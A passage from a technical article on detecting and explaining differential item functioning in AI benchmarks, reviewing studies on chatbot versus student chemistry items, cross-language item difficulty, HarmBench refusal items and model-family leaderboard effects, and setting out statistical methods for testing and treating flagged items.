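| Chemistry, Mantel-Haenszel | 5–7, 11, 14, 15, 21, 22 | 1–3, 12, 13, 16–19 |
| Entrance exam, logistic regression | 11, 13–15, 34, 40 | 16, 21, 25, 31 |
| Entrance exam, Mantel-Haenszel | 15 items, including 16, 21, 25 and 31 | 14 items, including 11, 13–15, 34 and 40 |

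Both methods flagged the same 20 items that logistic regression found, but the two methods gave opposite directions for every item. If the directions from one method were random, the chance of opposite directions on all 20 items would be about one in a million.

The raw scores are consistent with the logistic regression. Students averaged 71% on the chemistry test and chatbots 76%, so matching on ability should not much change the gaps between the two groups on individual items. Yet all 17 Mantel-Haenszel flags in chemistry are in the opposite direction to the raw gap. For example, item 6 is listed as easier for chatbots, although they solved it about half as often as students did.

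The most likely explanation is that the two group labels were swapped in the Mantel-Haenszel step. Swapping them inverts every odds ratio but leaves the p-values unchanged, and switching them back would make the two methods agree on all 20 items. This explanation is inferred from the published results, and Zeinfeld and colleagues do not report such an error.

Zeinfeld and colleagues instead treat the disagreement as a reason to doubt the Mantel-Haenszel test. They also use items 6 and 7 to illustrate how an item can favour chatbots at equal ability even though students have the higher raw score. Such reversals can happen, but probably did not happen here. (They mention a further conflict over chemistry item 1, but their list of logistic regression flags does not include that item.)

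### The placebo groups and the missing item

To measure false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of 60 people and repeated the analysis 50 times for each exam. They concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel test was too noisy to use alone, because it flagged many items once or twice and a few in up to 10% of the runs. But their counts add up to 67 false flags in 2,000 significance tests on the entrance exam (3.4%) and 28 in 1,100 on the chemistry exam (2.5%). Both rates are below the 5% that a significance test allows.

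Logistic regression produced no false flags on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test it produced between 31 and 40, slightly more than the Mantel-Haenszel test. Most were on items 5, 9 and 10, whose correlations with the rest of the test were only 0.04 to 0.11. The researchers therefore recommend logistic regression for items with a correlation of at least 0.20. This precaution is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from three items in one test.

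The placebo groups could not reveal the most serious risk, because they were made up of separate people, while the chatbot group was six models answering repeatedly. If each model always gave the same answer, the 48% success rate on item 6 would mean that three of the six models failed it. Six students chosen at random would include at least three failures about 0.9% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence if only one item had been tested, but it is much weaker after testing 22. A better placebo group would have been six students, with each student's answers copied 20 times.

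The analysis also seems to have missed one of the largest differences. Every chatbot run solved chemistry item 20, compared with 55% of students, but neither method flagged it. When one group has no wrong answers on an item, logistic regression has no finite estimate of the group difference and the odds ratio is zero or infinite. The software may have dropped the item for that reason. The torch_measure function can miss extreme DIF in a similar way.

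### What the chemistry experts saw

Two chemistry experts reviewed the items that logistic regression had flagged, first separately and then together. Their explanations cover eight of the ten:

| Item | Students (%) | Chatbots (%) | Experts' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56 | 87 | Avoiding the misconception that sodium chloride consists of atoms |
| 16 | 43 | 92 | Tracking amounts and concentrations through several steps |
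| 17 | 48 | 98 | Applying conservation of matter to a whole system |
| 19 | 37 | 80 | Assigning oxidation states by rule |
| 6, 7 | 92, 97 | 48, 67 | Reading partial diagrams of particles in solution |
| 14 | 83 | 46 | Interpreting a phrase about gas volume, then a long calculation |
| 15 | 78 | 37 | Seeing why it matters that volumes "were measured under the same conditions" |

The experts concluded that chatbots did well where formal rules determine the answer, and badly on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The diagram explanation is plausible, particularly for the older models. The long-calculation explanation is less convincing, because item 16 also has several steps and strongly favours the chatbots. The published explanations don't cover item 22, which the chatbots solved in only 24% of runs, the lowest rate on the test.

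The experts knew which group each flagged item favoured, and they did not compare the flagged items with unflagged ones, a limitation that Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge. If most of the unflagged items also had diagrams, diagrams would explain little. The researchers also warn that the newer models may have seen some items during training. Their data show that different chemistry items were hard for these six chatbots and for these students, but the experts' explanations are still hypotheses.

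### The same benchmark in different languages

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen, avoids one difficulty of comparing people with chatbots, because the same models answered every language version of each benchmark. They were open-weight models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, far weaker than frontier models. For MGSM, 102 models each answered 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. For Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, 103 models each answered 400 questions in seven languages.

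The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model to each language, and for Global MMLU also to each of six subject areas, then compared item difficulties with those in English. On MGSM, 48.3% of the tested items had significant DIF, with an average absolute shift of 1.14 logits. The share of items flagged ranged from 34% to 63% across the ten languages and was highest for Swahili and Telugu.

The Global MMLU averages, 31.8% and 1.50 logits, depend heavily on one language:

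| Language | Items flagged (%) | Average absolute shift (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0 | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4 | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3 | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1 | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6 | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1 | 2.67 |

Without Swahili, the averages would be 24.3% and 1.27 logits. Factors that could contribute to these results include the anchors, estimation noise, the models' knowledge of each language, and translation errors.

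Dhar and colleagues chose the anchor items using the same data they used to estimate DIF. On MGSM, the anchors were the 63 items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages, and the other 187 were tested. The 48.3% flagged is therefore a share of only the items with less stable ranks. If the anchors count as unflagged, the flagged share falls to 36% of all MGSM items and about 24% of all Global MMLU items.

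Stable ranks do not guarantee that the anchors are sound, since items that all become harder by the same amount keep their ranks. Very easy and very hard items also tend to have stable ranks, because they can move in only one direction, but their difficulties are the hardest to estimate. Faulty anchors would shift all of a language's DIF estimates in the same direction, but the published averages use absolute shifts, so it is impossible to tell from them whether this happened.

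Estimation noise also raises an average of absolute shifts, because positive and negative errors don't cancel. On MGSM, a typical standard error of 0.4 logits would be plausible with 100 independent models. If shifts and errors are normally distributed, this would add only about 0.05 logits to the average. A standard error of 0.8 logits would add only about 0.2, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the MGSM result.

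Noise may matter more on Global MMLU, where the shifts were larger but fewer were significant. In most combinations of language and subject, ranking the models on half of the items, chosen with the Rasch model, gave exactly the same order as ranking them on the full set. That would happen if nearly all models got each omitted item right, or nearly all got it wrong. Difficulty estimates for such items are very uncertain. If 102 of 103 models solve an item in English and 100 solve it in German, that difference of two models changes the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.1.

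The researchers checked the reliability of their discrimination and guessing estimates by fitting them separately on random halves of the models. They did not report the same check for the Rasch difficulties used in the DIF analysis, but they compared two ways of fitting those difficulties. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.93 on average and 0.75 in the worst case.

STEM had the largest share of flagged items, at 45%, even though science items kept their difficulty ranks across languages better than other items did. Humanities had the smallest share, at 24%. Business items had a larger average shift than STEM items, 1.84 logits against 1.66, but only 33% of them were flagged. A high share of flagged items may partly reflect how precisely a subject's item difficulties could be estimated.

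**Language skill** can cause DIF even when every translation is perfect. Suppose models solve two four-option items 95% and 30% of the time in English. If they understand only 30% of Swahili questions and guess on the rest, they solve the Swahili versions about 46% and 26% of the time. The log-odds fall by 3.1 on the first item and 0.2 on the second, so their relative difficulty changes by 2.9 logits. This example is simplified, but it shows how many models' poor knowledge of a language could produce shifts as large as those for Swahili.

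The Rasch model adds to the problem because it ignores differences in discrimination. A general drop in ability can then look like DIF on items that discriminate more sharply than the anchors. The two-parameter model fitted all 53 of the study's response matrices better, so the items probably differed in discrimination. The researchers compared only item difficulty because discrimination varied too much between languages to provide anchors.

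**Translation errors** are the explanation with the least direct evidence. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing flagged items, but they did not report examining the translations. Testing models fluent in Swahili could help show whether an item is mistranslated or is difficult only because weaker models know little Swahili. Fluent models should have little trouble with the second kind of item, but a serious mistranslation should mislead them too.

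The researchers conclude that the instability belongs to particular items rather than to whole languages. But the anchors remove each language's average difference before the analysis begins, so only differences between items remain. The large gap between Spanish and Swahili suggests that language still matters a great deal. In an appendix, the researchers call matching models on ability across languages "ill-defined", because language itself affects their performance. The MGSM results are good evidence that many problems change in relative difficulty between languages, but not that faulty wording is the cause.

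### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, by Stewart, Botter and colleagues, shows how much a result can depend on the matching score. HarmBench has 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests with a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single refusal ability, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 items at their strict cutoff. When they matched the models on a separate ability for each type of request, it flagged one. A version of logistic regression flagged 17 items with the single ability and two with the separate abilities.

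This would be expected if HarmBench measures several abilities, as Ai2's analysis also suggested. The estimated abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the ability for copyright requests correlated with them at 0.60 or less. The researchers suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model has memorised it. A model that hasn't memorised a song's lyrics can pass the item even if it has no tendency to refuse.

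However, fewer flags do not show that the companies' models behave alike. The researchers note that if one company's models handled all copyright requests better, matching on the copyright score would treat that advantage as ability. An item can also drop just below a strict cutoff without its effect shrinking much.

The researchers found no flagged items when they compared closed models with mostly open-weight ones, even though those groups were larger. This may be because those groups mix models from several companies, so any one company's quirks have less influence. In the comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic, the models in each group share one developer's training methods, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated the number of flags.

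The scoring is another possible cause. Two language models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-4o, judged the answers, and an answer passed only if both gave it a perfect score. If GPT-4o gave higher scores to the way OpenAI models phrase refusals, some items could favour those models for reasons unrelated to safety. Rescoring the same answers with other judges would test this.

### Model families and close rankings

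Zheng and Yang then tested whether DIF between model families affects leaderboards. Within each subject and difficulty level, they kept the half of the items with the least family DIF and weighted them to preserve the benchmark's original mix. They then ranked models from uploaders who had no part in choosing the items. The new rankings were similar to the old ones overall, with Kendall correlations from 0.90 to 0.95.

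Pairs of models with close scores were much less stable. The table covers pairs from different families and uploaders whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other. It compares the low-DIF items with random selections of the same size and mix.

| Benchmark | Pairs that changed order with low-DIF items (%) | Pairs that changed order with random items, median (%) |
|---|---|---|
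| MMLU-Pro | 47.1 | 18.5 |
| BBH | 42.1 | 25.2 |
| MMLU | 40.7 | 16.3 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9 | 11.4 |
| WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns | 33.8 | 34.7 |

On four of the five benchmarks, choosing items by DIF changed the order of close pairs of models far more often than choosing items at random did. A lead of less than one point on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. Pairs within the same family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often than with random items, so differences between families don't explain all of the effect. The size of the effect also depends on the method of adjusting for ability. On MMLU, a different method reduced the excess over random items from 24 percentage points to 9.

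The results do not show that the low-DIF ranking is more accurate. No family gained on every benchmark, and removing items with DIF may also remove items on which a family has a real strength. Zheng and Yang found some support for that possibility. For each family, they picked the subjects or tasks with the largest average effects in one half of the uploaders, and in 58 of 60 cases the effect had the same direction in the other half.

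Such consistency across a whole subject would be expected if some families had learned more law or mathematics than others. But a surface feature that appeared throughout a subject or task could produce the same pattern. Many BBH tasks have their own answer format, so a family that handled one format badly would do worse throughout the task that used it.

### Suspected features and actual changes

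None of the four analyses specified a surface feature in advance and then confirmed its effect by changing it. In Zeinfeld and colleagues' study, experts proposed explanations after seeing which items were flagged. Dhar and colleagues compared two language versions of each item, but translation changes every word at once. The HarmBench analysis used item types that were fixed beforehand, but they differ in content as well as form.

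Zheng and Yang came closest, because they chose their ten kinds of content before labelling any items. The list included some aspects of wording, such as negation and wordplay, and the need to tell similar answer options apart, but not option length or the position of the right answer. None of the ten was reliably linked to DIF, so there was no promising candidate to alter.

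## Explaining a flagged item and deciding what to do with it

An analyst who flags an item knows that equally able models from two groups perform differently on it, but not why. The item might have an awkward answer format, a wrong answer key or a topic that one company's training data covered unusually well. Because it might also be a good question, a flag alone is not a reason to change the benchmark.

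### The second ability behind DIF

Psychometricians usually explain DIF by a second ability. The item draws on it as well as on the ability the benchmark should measure, and groups matched on the intended ability differ in the second one. Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, credit this account to several researchers, including Shealy and Stout, the developers of SIBTEST. If $\theta_1$ is the intended ability and $\theta_2$ the second one, the log-odds of a correct answer to item $j$ are

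$$a_{1j}\theta_1 + a_{2j}\theta_2 + d_j$$

The item has the same parameters in both groups. An analyst who matches only on $\theta_1$ still finds a gap of roughly

$$a_{2j}\left(\bar\theta_{2F} - \bar\theta_{2R}\right)$$

where the two averages are for focal and reference models at the same level of $\theta_1$. The earlier formula for a spurious feature is a special case, with reliance on the feature as $\theta_2$.

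Matched groups can differ in the second ability even if the whole groups do not. Suppose the two abilities correlate at 0.5 within each group and both have a standard deviation of one logit. The groups have the same average $\theta_2$, but the focal group's average $\theta_1$ is one logit lower. A focal model with the same $\theta_1$ as a reference model is then one logit further above its own group's average, so its expected $\theta_2$ is half a logit higher than the reference model's. An item with $a_{2j} = 1$ would be half a logit easier for the focal model. An analyst checking a suspected second ability should therefore compare matched models, not group averages.

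A second ability may also matter only for some test takers. Ackerman and Ma give the example of mathematics story problems written at a fourth-grade reading level. Fourth graders' answers depend on both reading and mathematics ability, but fifth graders' answers depend mostly on mathematics, because nearly all fifth graders can read the problems. Similarly, an answer format that confuses small models may cause no DIF among stronger ones.

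To find items that draw on a second ability, Ackerman and Ma fit a two-dimensional response model and draw each item as an arrow. The arrow's angle from the $\theta_1$ axis is

$$\arccos\frac{a_{1j}}{\sqrt{a_{1j}^2 + a_{2j}^2}}$$

An item with weights of 1 and 0.2 on the two abilities has an angle of 11 degrees, and one with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 has an angle of 53 degrees. On most standardised tests, the arrows fit within a sector of 30 to 45 degrees. Items whose arrows fall outside the sector that test makers consider valid deserve a closer look, even before anyone compares groups. A 101-item graduate admission test was an exception. Scores up to 35 mostly reflected one ability, scores from 35 to 80 the other, and scores above 85 the first again. Matching test takers on their total score would therefore equate them on different abilities at different score levels.

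A second ability doesn't explain every case of DIF. Ackerman and Ma show that two groups with identical distributions of both abilities can still produce DIF if they solve problems in different ways. Models that write and run code for a counting problem might differ in this way from models that count in words. Wu objects in *Does DIF signal a lack of essential unidimensionality?* that researchers often attribute DIF to an additional dimension without evidence that one exists, when other explanations would also fit. For AI models, those include poor anchors, a response curve of the wrong shape, and an automatic judge that gives higher scores to one model family's style.

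### Whether the second ability belongs to the construct

*Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2025) uses two terms from Roussos and Stout. A second ability that an item draws on is auxiliary if the test makers intend the item to measure it, and a nuisance if they do not.

The first item asks how far a car moving at 60 miles per hour travels before it stops if it slows by 5 metres per second every second. A model has to know the formula for stopping distance and convert miles per hour to metres per second. Suppose the item has a weight of 0.8 on unit conversion, and focal models are one logit worse at conversion than reference models with the same understanding of mechanics. A focal model then has a 31% chance of success where a reference model has a 50% chance. If the benchmark is meant to measure how well models solve engineering problems, unit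 conversion is auxiliary and the item is sound. If it is meant to measure conceptual understanding of mechanics, conversion is a nuisance, and an editor could give the speed in metres per second.

The second item gives everything in metric units but requires the answer as a fraction in lowest terms between two vertical bars. Suppose it has a weight of 0.8 on the ability to follow unusual formats, and focal models are one logit worse at that. The success rates are again 50% for reference models and 31% for focal models. The ability to follow unusual formats is a nuisance under almost any definition of physics ability. But a benchmark of instruction following would be meant to measure that ability, so physics would be the nuisance there.

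The DIF statistics for these two items would be identical, so the developer has to decide from the definition of the construct. "Physics reasoning" is too vague because it doesn't settle whether a model that understands mechanics but can't convert units should get a lower score. Developers should write down the answer before they know which companies would benefit. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that developers frequently skip expert review of what a benchmark covers and build benchmarks from convenient existing data. An analyst may then have to supply the definition after the fact, and should disclose that they did.

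If the second ability is auxiliary, the analyst can add a second matching score, as in the earlier geometry example. This is easiest when separate items measure each ability. *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data* points out that researchers have paid too little attention to items that, like the stopping-distance problem, draw on two abilities at once.

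### How well people explain DIF

People don't seem to be very good at explaining DIF by reading items, though the evidence is limited. Ackerman and Ma consider finding the reason for DIF the real challenge, since software makes detecting it routine. They end their article with four items from a standardised test and invite readers to guess which group each one favoured.

*Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025), the largest study of item wording, used a language model instead of human reviewers. It analysed 42,180 English and mathematics items from American state tests for grades 3 to 11. Maeda and Lu trained the model to predict each item's DIF from its text, and tested it on items not used in training. The table shows five of their eight comparisons, with DIF on the delta scale.

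| Focal and reference groups | Standard deviation of DIF | Average standard error | Variance in DIF predicted from text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female and male | 0.52 | 0.27 | 32 |
| Asian and White | 0.72 | 0.46 | 20 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.49 | 0.31 | 16 |
| English learners and others | 0.89 | 0.37 | 8 |
| Native American and White | 0.40 | 0.47 | 4 |

Some of the variance is sampling error, which no method could have predicted. For gender, sampling error makes up about 27% of the variance, so the text predicted 32% out of a possible 73% or so. For Native American students, the typical error was larger than the whole spread of the estimates, which left little to predict. DIF varied the most for English learners, and sampling error made up only about 17% of that variance, but the text predicted just 8%. The causes may lie partly in the reading passages, images, graphs and tables, which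 Maeda and Lu had to leave out of the model's input.

They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words that contributed to it, to find the words most strongly linked to DIF. Items with words such as "narrator", "summarize" and "feelings" tended to favour girls, while those with "growth", "decay" and "rounded" tended to favour boys. Items with "quotient" and "equation" tended to favour Black and Hispanic students over White students with the same overall ability. Maeda and Lu conclude that most of the words reflect small areas of the curriculum that the tests cover on purpose. For example, if girls write better than boys with the same total score, writing items would show DIF because they are a minority of the test, as with Zieky's geometry questions. Reviewers who look for unfair content in such items will find none, which could explain why Maeda and Lu say expert reviews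 are often confusing or inconclusive.

The names John, Karen and Aaron looked more suspect because they tended to favour White students. Other words, such as "a", "for" and "is", seemed meaningless. The scores for individual words also depended on chance in training, since scores from two runs with different random seeds correlated at only 0.60.

The researchers based their conclusion about intended subject matter on their own reading of the word lists. The tests had also already been screened for fairness, so obvious bias should have been rare. A word can be linked to DIF without causing it. One item that favoured girls asked students to describe a narrator's feelings about some new companions and support their answer with details from the text. The word lists can't show whether it favoured girls because it was about feelings, required inference or called for a written answer instead of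 multiple choice.

The same approach would be much harder with AI models. If DIF among models varied as little as gender DIF did on these tests, estimates from 40 models per group would be so noisy that even a perfect account of how wording affects DIF could predict only about 15% of the variance in the estimates. An analyst with so few models would do better to test one suspected feature across many items.

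### Testing a named feature across items

The first step is to code the feature in every item, including the unflagged ones. The coders should not know which items have DIF or which group each item favours, because people easily see a tricky phrase in an item they already believe is tricky. They also need a rule that leaves little room for judgement, such as "the right option is at least 1.5 times as long as the average wrong option", which a program can apply. For vaguer features, two coders should work separately and report how often they agree. If half of the items have the feature and the coders misclassify 10% of the items with it and 10% of those without it, the estimated effect shrinks by a fifth.

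The analyst can then regress the DIF estimates on the feature:

$$\mathrm{DIF}_j = c + \beta x_j + u_j$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if item $j$ has the feature and 0 if not, $\beta$ is the average DIF associated with the feature, and $u_j$ is everything else. For option length, $x_j$ could also be −1 when a wrong option is the longest. Items with more precise DIF estimates should get more weight.

An advantage of this regression over testing single items is that a badly chosen anchor does not bias $\beta$ if all items have the same discrimination. The anchor then changes every DIF estimate by the same amount, which alters only $c$. In the earlier benchmark where six of ten items had the feature, the median rule made the four clean items look faulty. The regression would give a difference of 0.8 logits between the two kinds of item under any of the scales, though the analyst would still have to judge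 from the items' content which kind is affected. If discriminations vary, a wrong anchor shifts some items more than others and can bias $\beta$ too.

As with a bundle, pooling the items makes small effects detectable. Suppose 100 of 200 items have the feature, there are 40 models per group, and each DIF estimate has a standard error of 0.45 logits. If DIF from other causes has a standard deviation of 0.3 logits across items, the standard error of $\beta$ is about 0.08. An effect of 0.2 logits would then probably be detectable, whereas a gap on a single item would have to be about 1.3 logits.

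That standard error is too small if models within a group differ in how much they rely on the feature. An explanatory item response model includes this variation and fits everything in one step:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j + (\beta x_j + u_j)G_i + v_i x_j$$

As before, $G_i$ is 1 for focal models and 0 for reference models. The new term $v_i$ is how much model $i$'s reliance on the feature differs from its group's average. If $v_i$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, the true standard error of $\beta$ is about 0.14, not 0.08. Adding more models reduces this error, but adding more items hardly does. If related models rely on the feature to a similar degree, $v_i$ also needs a component shared by all models in a family.

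### Features that occur together

In a regression, one feature can appear to have an effect that is due to another. Suppose half of a benchmark's items have a long correct option. Of these, 80% are about law, compared with 20% of the other items. Law items are 0.5 logits easier for focal models than for equally able reference models, and option length has no effect. A regression on option length alone would still estimate its effect as 0.3 logits, which is 0.5 times the difference between 80% and 20%.

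Including both features in the regression solves this if the analyst has coded both and there are enough law items with short right options. In this example, the overlap between the features raises the standard error of each effect by about 25%. If every law item had a long right option and no other item did, no regression could separate their effects. The analyst would have to write new items or alter existing ones.

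Features that nobody has coded are a harder problem. Items from one source often share a topic, a writing style, an answer format and a publication date. An apparent effect of long answer options could instead arise because many of the items with long options came from a website that one company used for training. Comparing items with and without the coded feature within the same source and topic rules out many of these alternative explanations, but leaves fewer items to compare.

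### Process data as a measure of the nuisance

Process data record how a test taker reached an answer. For people, they include clicks and response times. For AI models, they could include tool calls, reasoning length and the probability given to each option. If these data measure the suspected nuisance factor, an analyst can match models on it and check whether the groups still differ on the flagged item.

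Chen, Zhang and Liu tried this with 13 computer-based tasks from an international survey of adult skills, using the logs of 8,398 people in 17 countries. They summarised each person's actions on a task in 100 numbers and combined these into one variable, $\eta$, for the equation

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = d + a_0\theta + a_1\eta + \lambda G$$

They chose the combination so that adding the group to the equation improved its fit as little as possible. $\eta$ is therefore whatever behaviour best accounts for the difference between the groups.

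One task asked people to sort emails into folders according to who could come to a party. People over 47 did worse on it than younger people of the same estimated ability, by 0.86 logits, which is about the difference between 30% and 50% success. To interpret $\eta$, Chen, Zhang and Liu read the logs with the most extreme values and noticed that they differed in the use of drag-and-drop. After they removed the part of $\eta$ related to ability, the remainder had a correlation of 0.61 with whether a person had dragged anything. The success rate was 74.4% among people who used drag-and-drop and 26.3% among the rest. They suggest that older people may be less familiar with the technique or may find the small text and narrow gaps between folders difficult.

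This explanation is much more specific than one a reviewer could get from the text of the task, but it has two weaknesses. One is that people who didn't understand the task, or gave up, would also have dragged fewer emails, so failing to drag may be a result of low ability as well as a cause of failure. The other is that the survey defines its construct as using digital technology to find information, communicate and perform practical tasks. Moving emails with a mouse is arguably part of that, which would make the second ability auxiliary.

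Correcting for $\eta$ also removed a lot of information about ability. In the logistic version, the information from the email task fell from 0.83 to 0.20, and the information from a task about buying a book fell from 0.51 to 0.01. A book-buying task scored this way would say almost nothing about problem solving. (The researchers had also estimated ability from all 13 tasks, including those with DIF, so the original gaps are uncertain.)

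Wallin and Huang warn that a group difference shrinking after process data are added doesn't establish that the recorded behaviour caused the difference. A short response time could mean fluency, guessing or lack of interest. Hwangbo, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* that platforms define and record actions inconsistently, and that choices made while cleaning the logs can strongly affect the results. If each company's AI agents run in that company's own software, a difference between groups in the number of recorded steps may come from how the software logs them.

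AI researchers can do better by measuring a model's preference for long options outside the benchmark. They could give each model a few hundred questions with no right answer and count how often it picks the longest option. That rate can't depend on whether the model knew the answers to the benchmark. Adding the rate to a logistic regression would show whether DIF remains between models with the same preference.

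### The effect on total scores

Some DIF matters for an item but not for the benchmark. Differential test functioning is the combined effect of all the items' DIF on the total score. For models of ability $\theta$, it is

$$D(\theta) = \sum_j \left[P_{jF}(\theta) - P_{jR}(\theta)\right]$$

where $P_{jF}$ and $P_{jR}$ are the focal and reference models' chances of success on item $j$. In a 200-item benchmark, suppose 20 items are 0.8 logits harder for focal models and the rest have no DIF. Where a reference model has a 50% chance of success on those items, a focal model has a 31% chance. It loses 20 × 0.19, or 3.8 correct answers, which is 1.9 percentage points of accuracy.

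| Reference model's success rate on the 20 items (%) | Change in accuracy if all 20 are harder for the focal model (points) | Change if 10 are harder and 10 easier (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 90 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| 98 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

An effect of 1.9 points is small compared with the gap between a weak and a strong model, but it could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores. The effect is much smaller on items that nearly all models solve. Effects in opposite directions cancel completely only when the success rate is near 50%, though the remainder is small at other rates. Wallin and Huang point out that even when effects cancel, the items may distort results within a content area. If all ten harder items were about optics, the focal models' optics scores would be too low even though their total scores were fair.

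Matching models on their total score across all items can hide this effect. Two models with the same total have the same number of correct answers, so one that does worse on some items must do better on others. The item gaps therefore add up to zero, whatever the true effect. To estimate the effect on totals, the analyst needs a scale built from sound anchors and has to add up the estimated gaps for all items, since the estimates for flagged items alone tend to be too large.

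### Revising, removing or keeping the item

The first step is to rule out obvious faults, because they are the easiest to verify. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a method by Truong and colleagues (2025) that uses response patterns to find wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording and grading bugs. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious items had a fault. If an answer key is wrong and one group of models matches it unusually often, those models may have memorised the benchmark.

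| What the evidence supports | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A wrong key or a grading error | Correct it and rescore all models |
| A spurious feature that an editor can remove | Revise the item and test all models again |
| A spurious feature that the item can't do without | Replace the item with another on the same content |
| A second ability that belongs to the construct | Keep the item |
| No particular explanation | Keep the item and report scores with and without it |

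Revising a flagged item preserves its content but creates a new item. The new item may differ in difficulty, so the old results no longer apply and the benchmark needs a new version number. The analyst should also check whether the DIF is gone, because the editor may have removed the wrong feature.

Another option is to keep the item but give it separate parameters for each group. The item then helps to rank models within a group but no longer affects the comparison between groups. Wallin and Huang mention this as a way to keep information that would be lost by removing the item. It suits a research study of abilities better than a public leaderboard. In the 200-item example, a focal and a reference model with the same correct answers would get different ability estimates, with the focal model about 0.08 logits higher. Few people would accept a leaderboard that gave one company's models extra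 credit. There would also be no item parameters for a new model that belonged to neither group.

Removal is the simplest treatment, and Chen, Zhang and Liu say that test makers often discard items with significant DIF. Cutting 18 of 200 items raises the standard error of a model's accuracy by only about 5%, but it can reduce coverage far more. Suppose 24 of 200 physics items require unit conversion, and the analyst removes 18 of them because they are harder for focal models. The share of conversion items falls from 12% to 3%. If each removed item had a gap of 19 percentage points, the focal models' total scores also lose a disadvantage of about 1.7 points. That is an improvement if unit conversion is a nuisance, but it hides a real weakness if conversion is part of the construct.

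This danger is greatest for content that makes up a small part of a benchmark, because the total score mostly reflects the rest. If developers remove flagged items after every round of testing, the benchmark will gradually lose its less common topics. Developers can prevent this by setting a minimum number of items for each topic in advance, because they then have to replace the items they remove.

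### What to report

A report on flagged items should let readers disagree with the decisions and see what difference that would make. Besides the groups, anchors and effect sizes from the earlier checklist, it should state:

- the definition of the construct, and whether the developer wrote it before or after seeing the flags
- the proposed cause of each flag, the evidence for it and any other features that occur with it
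- the treatment of each item and the rule behind it
- the number of items on each topic before and after the changes
- the estimated effect of DIF on total scores, and every model's score under both the original and the revised benchmark.

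## Confirming a suspected feature by other tests

The best way to confirm that a feature causes DIF is to change the feature and see whether the DIF disappears. A regression of DIF on item features can't show which feature is the cause, because items that share one feature usually share others. If an editor only shortens an item's long option, the item's topic, source and difficulty stay the same, so they can't explain a change in the results.

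### Designing the experiment

Suppose reference models solve a flagged item 50% of the time and equally able focal models solve it 69% of the time, a gap of 0.8 logits. The correct option is unusually long. After an editor shortens it, the success rates fall to 48% and 50%, and the gap shrinks to 0.08 logits, so length explains about nine-tenths of the DIF. If the log-odds of success had fallen equally in both groups, length would affect the item but would not explain its DIF.

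With 40 models per group, results on one item are too noisy for this calculation, so the analyst should alter many items and fit them together:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j + (\beta + u_j + v_i)\,x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ receives item $j$ with the feature and 0 if it receives the version without the feature. The average effect of the feature is $\beta$, and $u_j$ and $v_i$ are how far the effect for item $j$ and model $i$ departs from that average. If $u_j$ varies widely, the feature matters on only some items. If the average $v_i$ differs between the groups, the feature produces DIF.

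Each model can usually answer both versions, so random assignment is necessary only when there are too many versions to run or each attempt is expensive. For example, twelve options have 479 million possible orders. In those cases, the analyst should randomly draw a version for each model and item, in equal proportions within each group. Running the versions in random order also helps prevent an unannounced update to an online service from affecting one version more than the other.

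When a model answers both versions, the evidence comes from the items where its results differ. Suppose it answers 200 items and solves 30 only in the original version and 15 only in the altered one. Its accuracy has fallen by 7.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.3. Some of those 45 results would have changed even if the items had not been altered, as Fonseca Rivera's repeated runs showed, so the analyst should also run the original version twice and count the changes between the two runs.

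### Checking that the task has stayed the same

An altered item may be harder for a legitimate reason. Expert review and a control edit help guard against this, as they do for edited anchor items. The experts should solve both versions without seeing the answer key, and the analyst should compare the versions on every measurable property that might affect difficulty, such as the size of the numbers, text length and word rarity.

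Reversing the feature is another check. As with testing two opposite bundles, a general loss of clarity could not produce effects in both directions.

The altered items should also still measure the construct, which the analyst can check by correlating models' scores on them with scores on a different benchmark of the same capability, preferably one in another format. Removing a spurious feature should leave that correlation unchanged or raise it. A clear fall would suggest that the edit also removed some of what the items need to measure the capability.

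### Experiments on option order

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks, rotating the options so that each one appeared once in every position. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of items on which the model's chosen answer changes with the order, and the positional skew, which is how unevenly the answers to those items are spread across the letters. Multiplying the two gives a common overall measure of bias, the standard deviation of how often the model chooses each letter.

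Models with the same value on that overall measure can behave very differently. A model that flips on 30% of four-option items, and on those items chooses A 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time, has an overall bias of 0.026. A model that flips on only 10% of items, but on those chooses A 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time, has the same overall bias. Shuffling the options might affect the first model on many items and the second on few.

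Flip rates fell sharply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. This is partly because high accuracy limits how many items can flip. A model with 95% accuracy on 100 four-option items gives 20 wrong answers across the four orders, and an item can flip only if at least one of its answers is wrong, so at most 20 items can flip. But the pattern also held where this limit had no effect. In most of these tests, the models chose a letter without reasoning first, so the flip rates may not apply to models that reason first.

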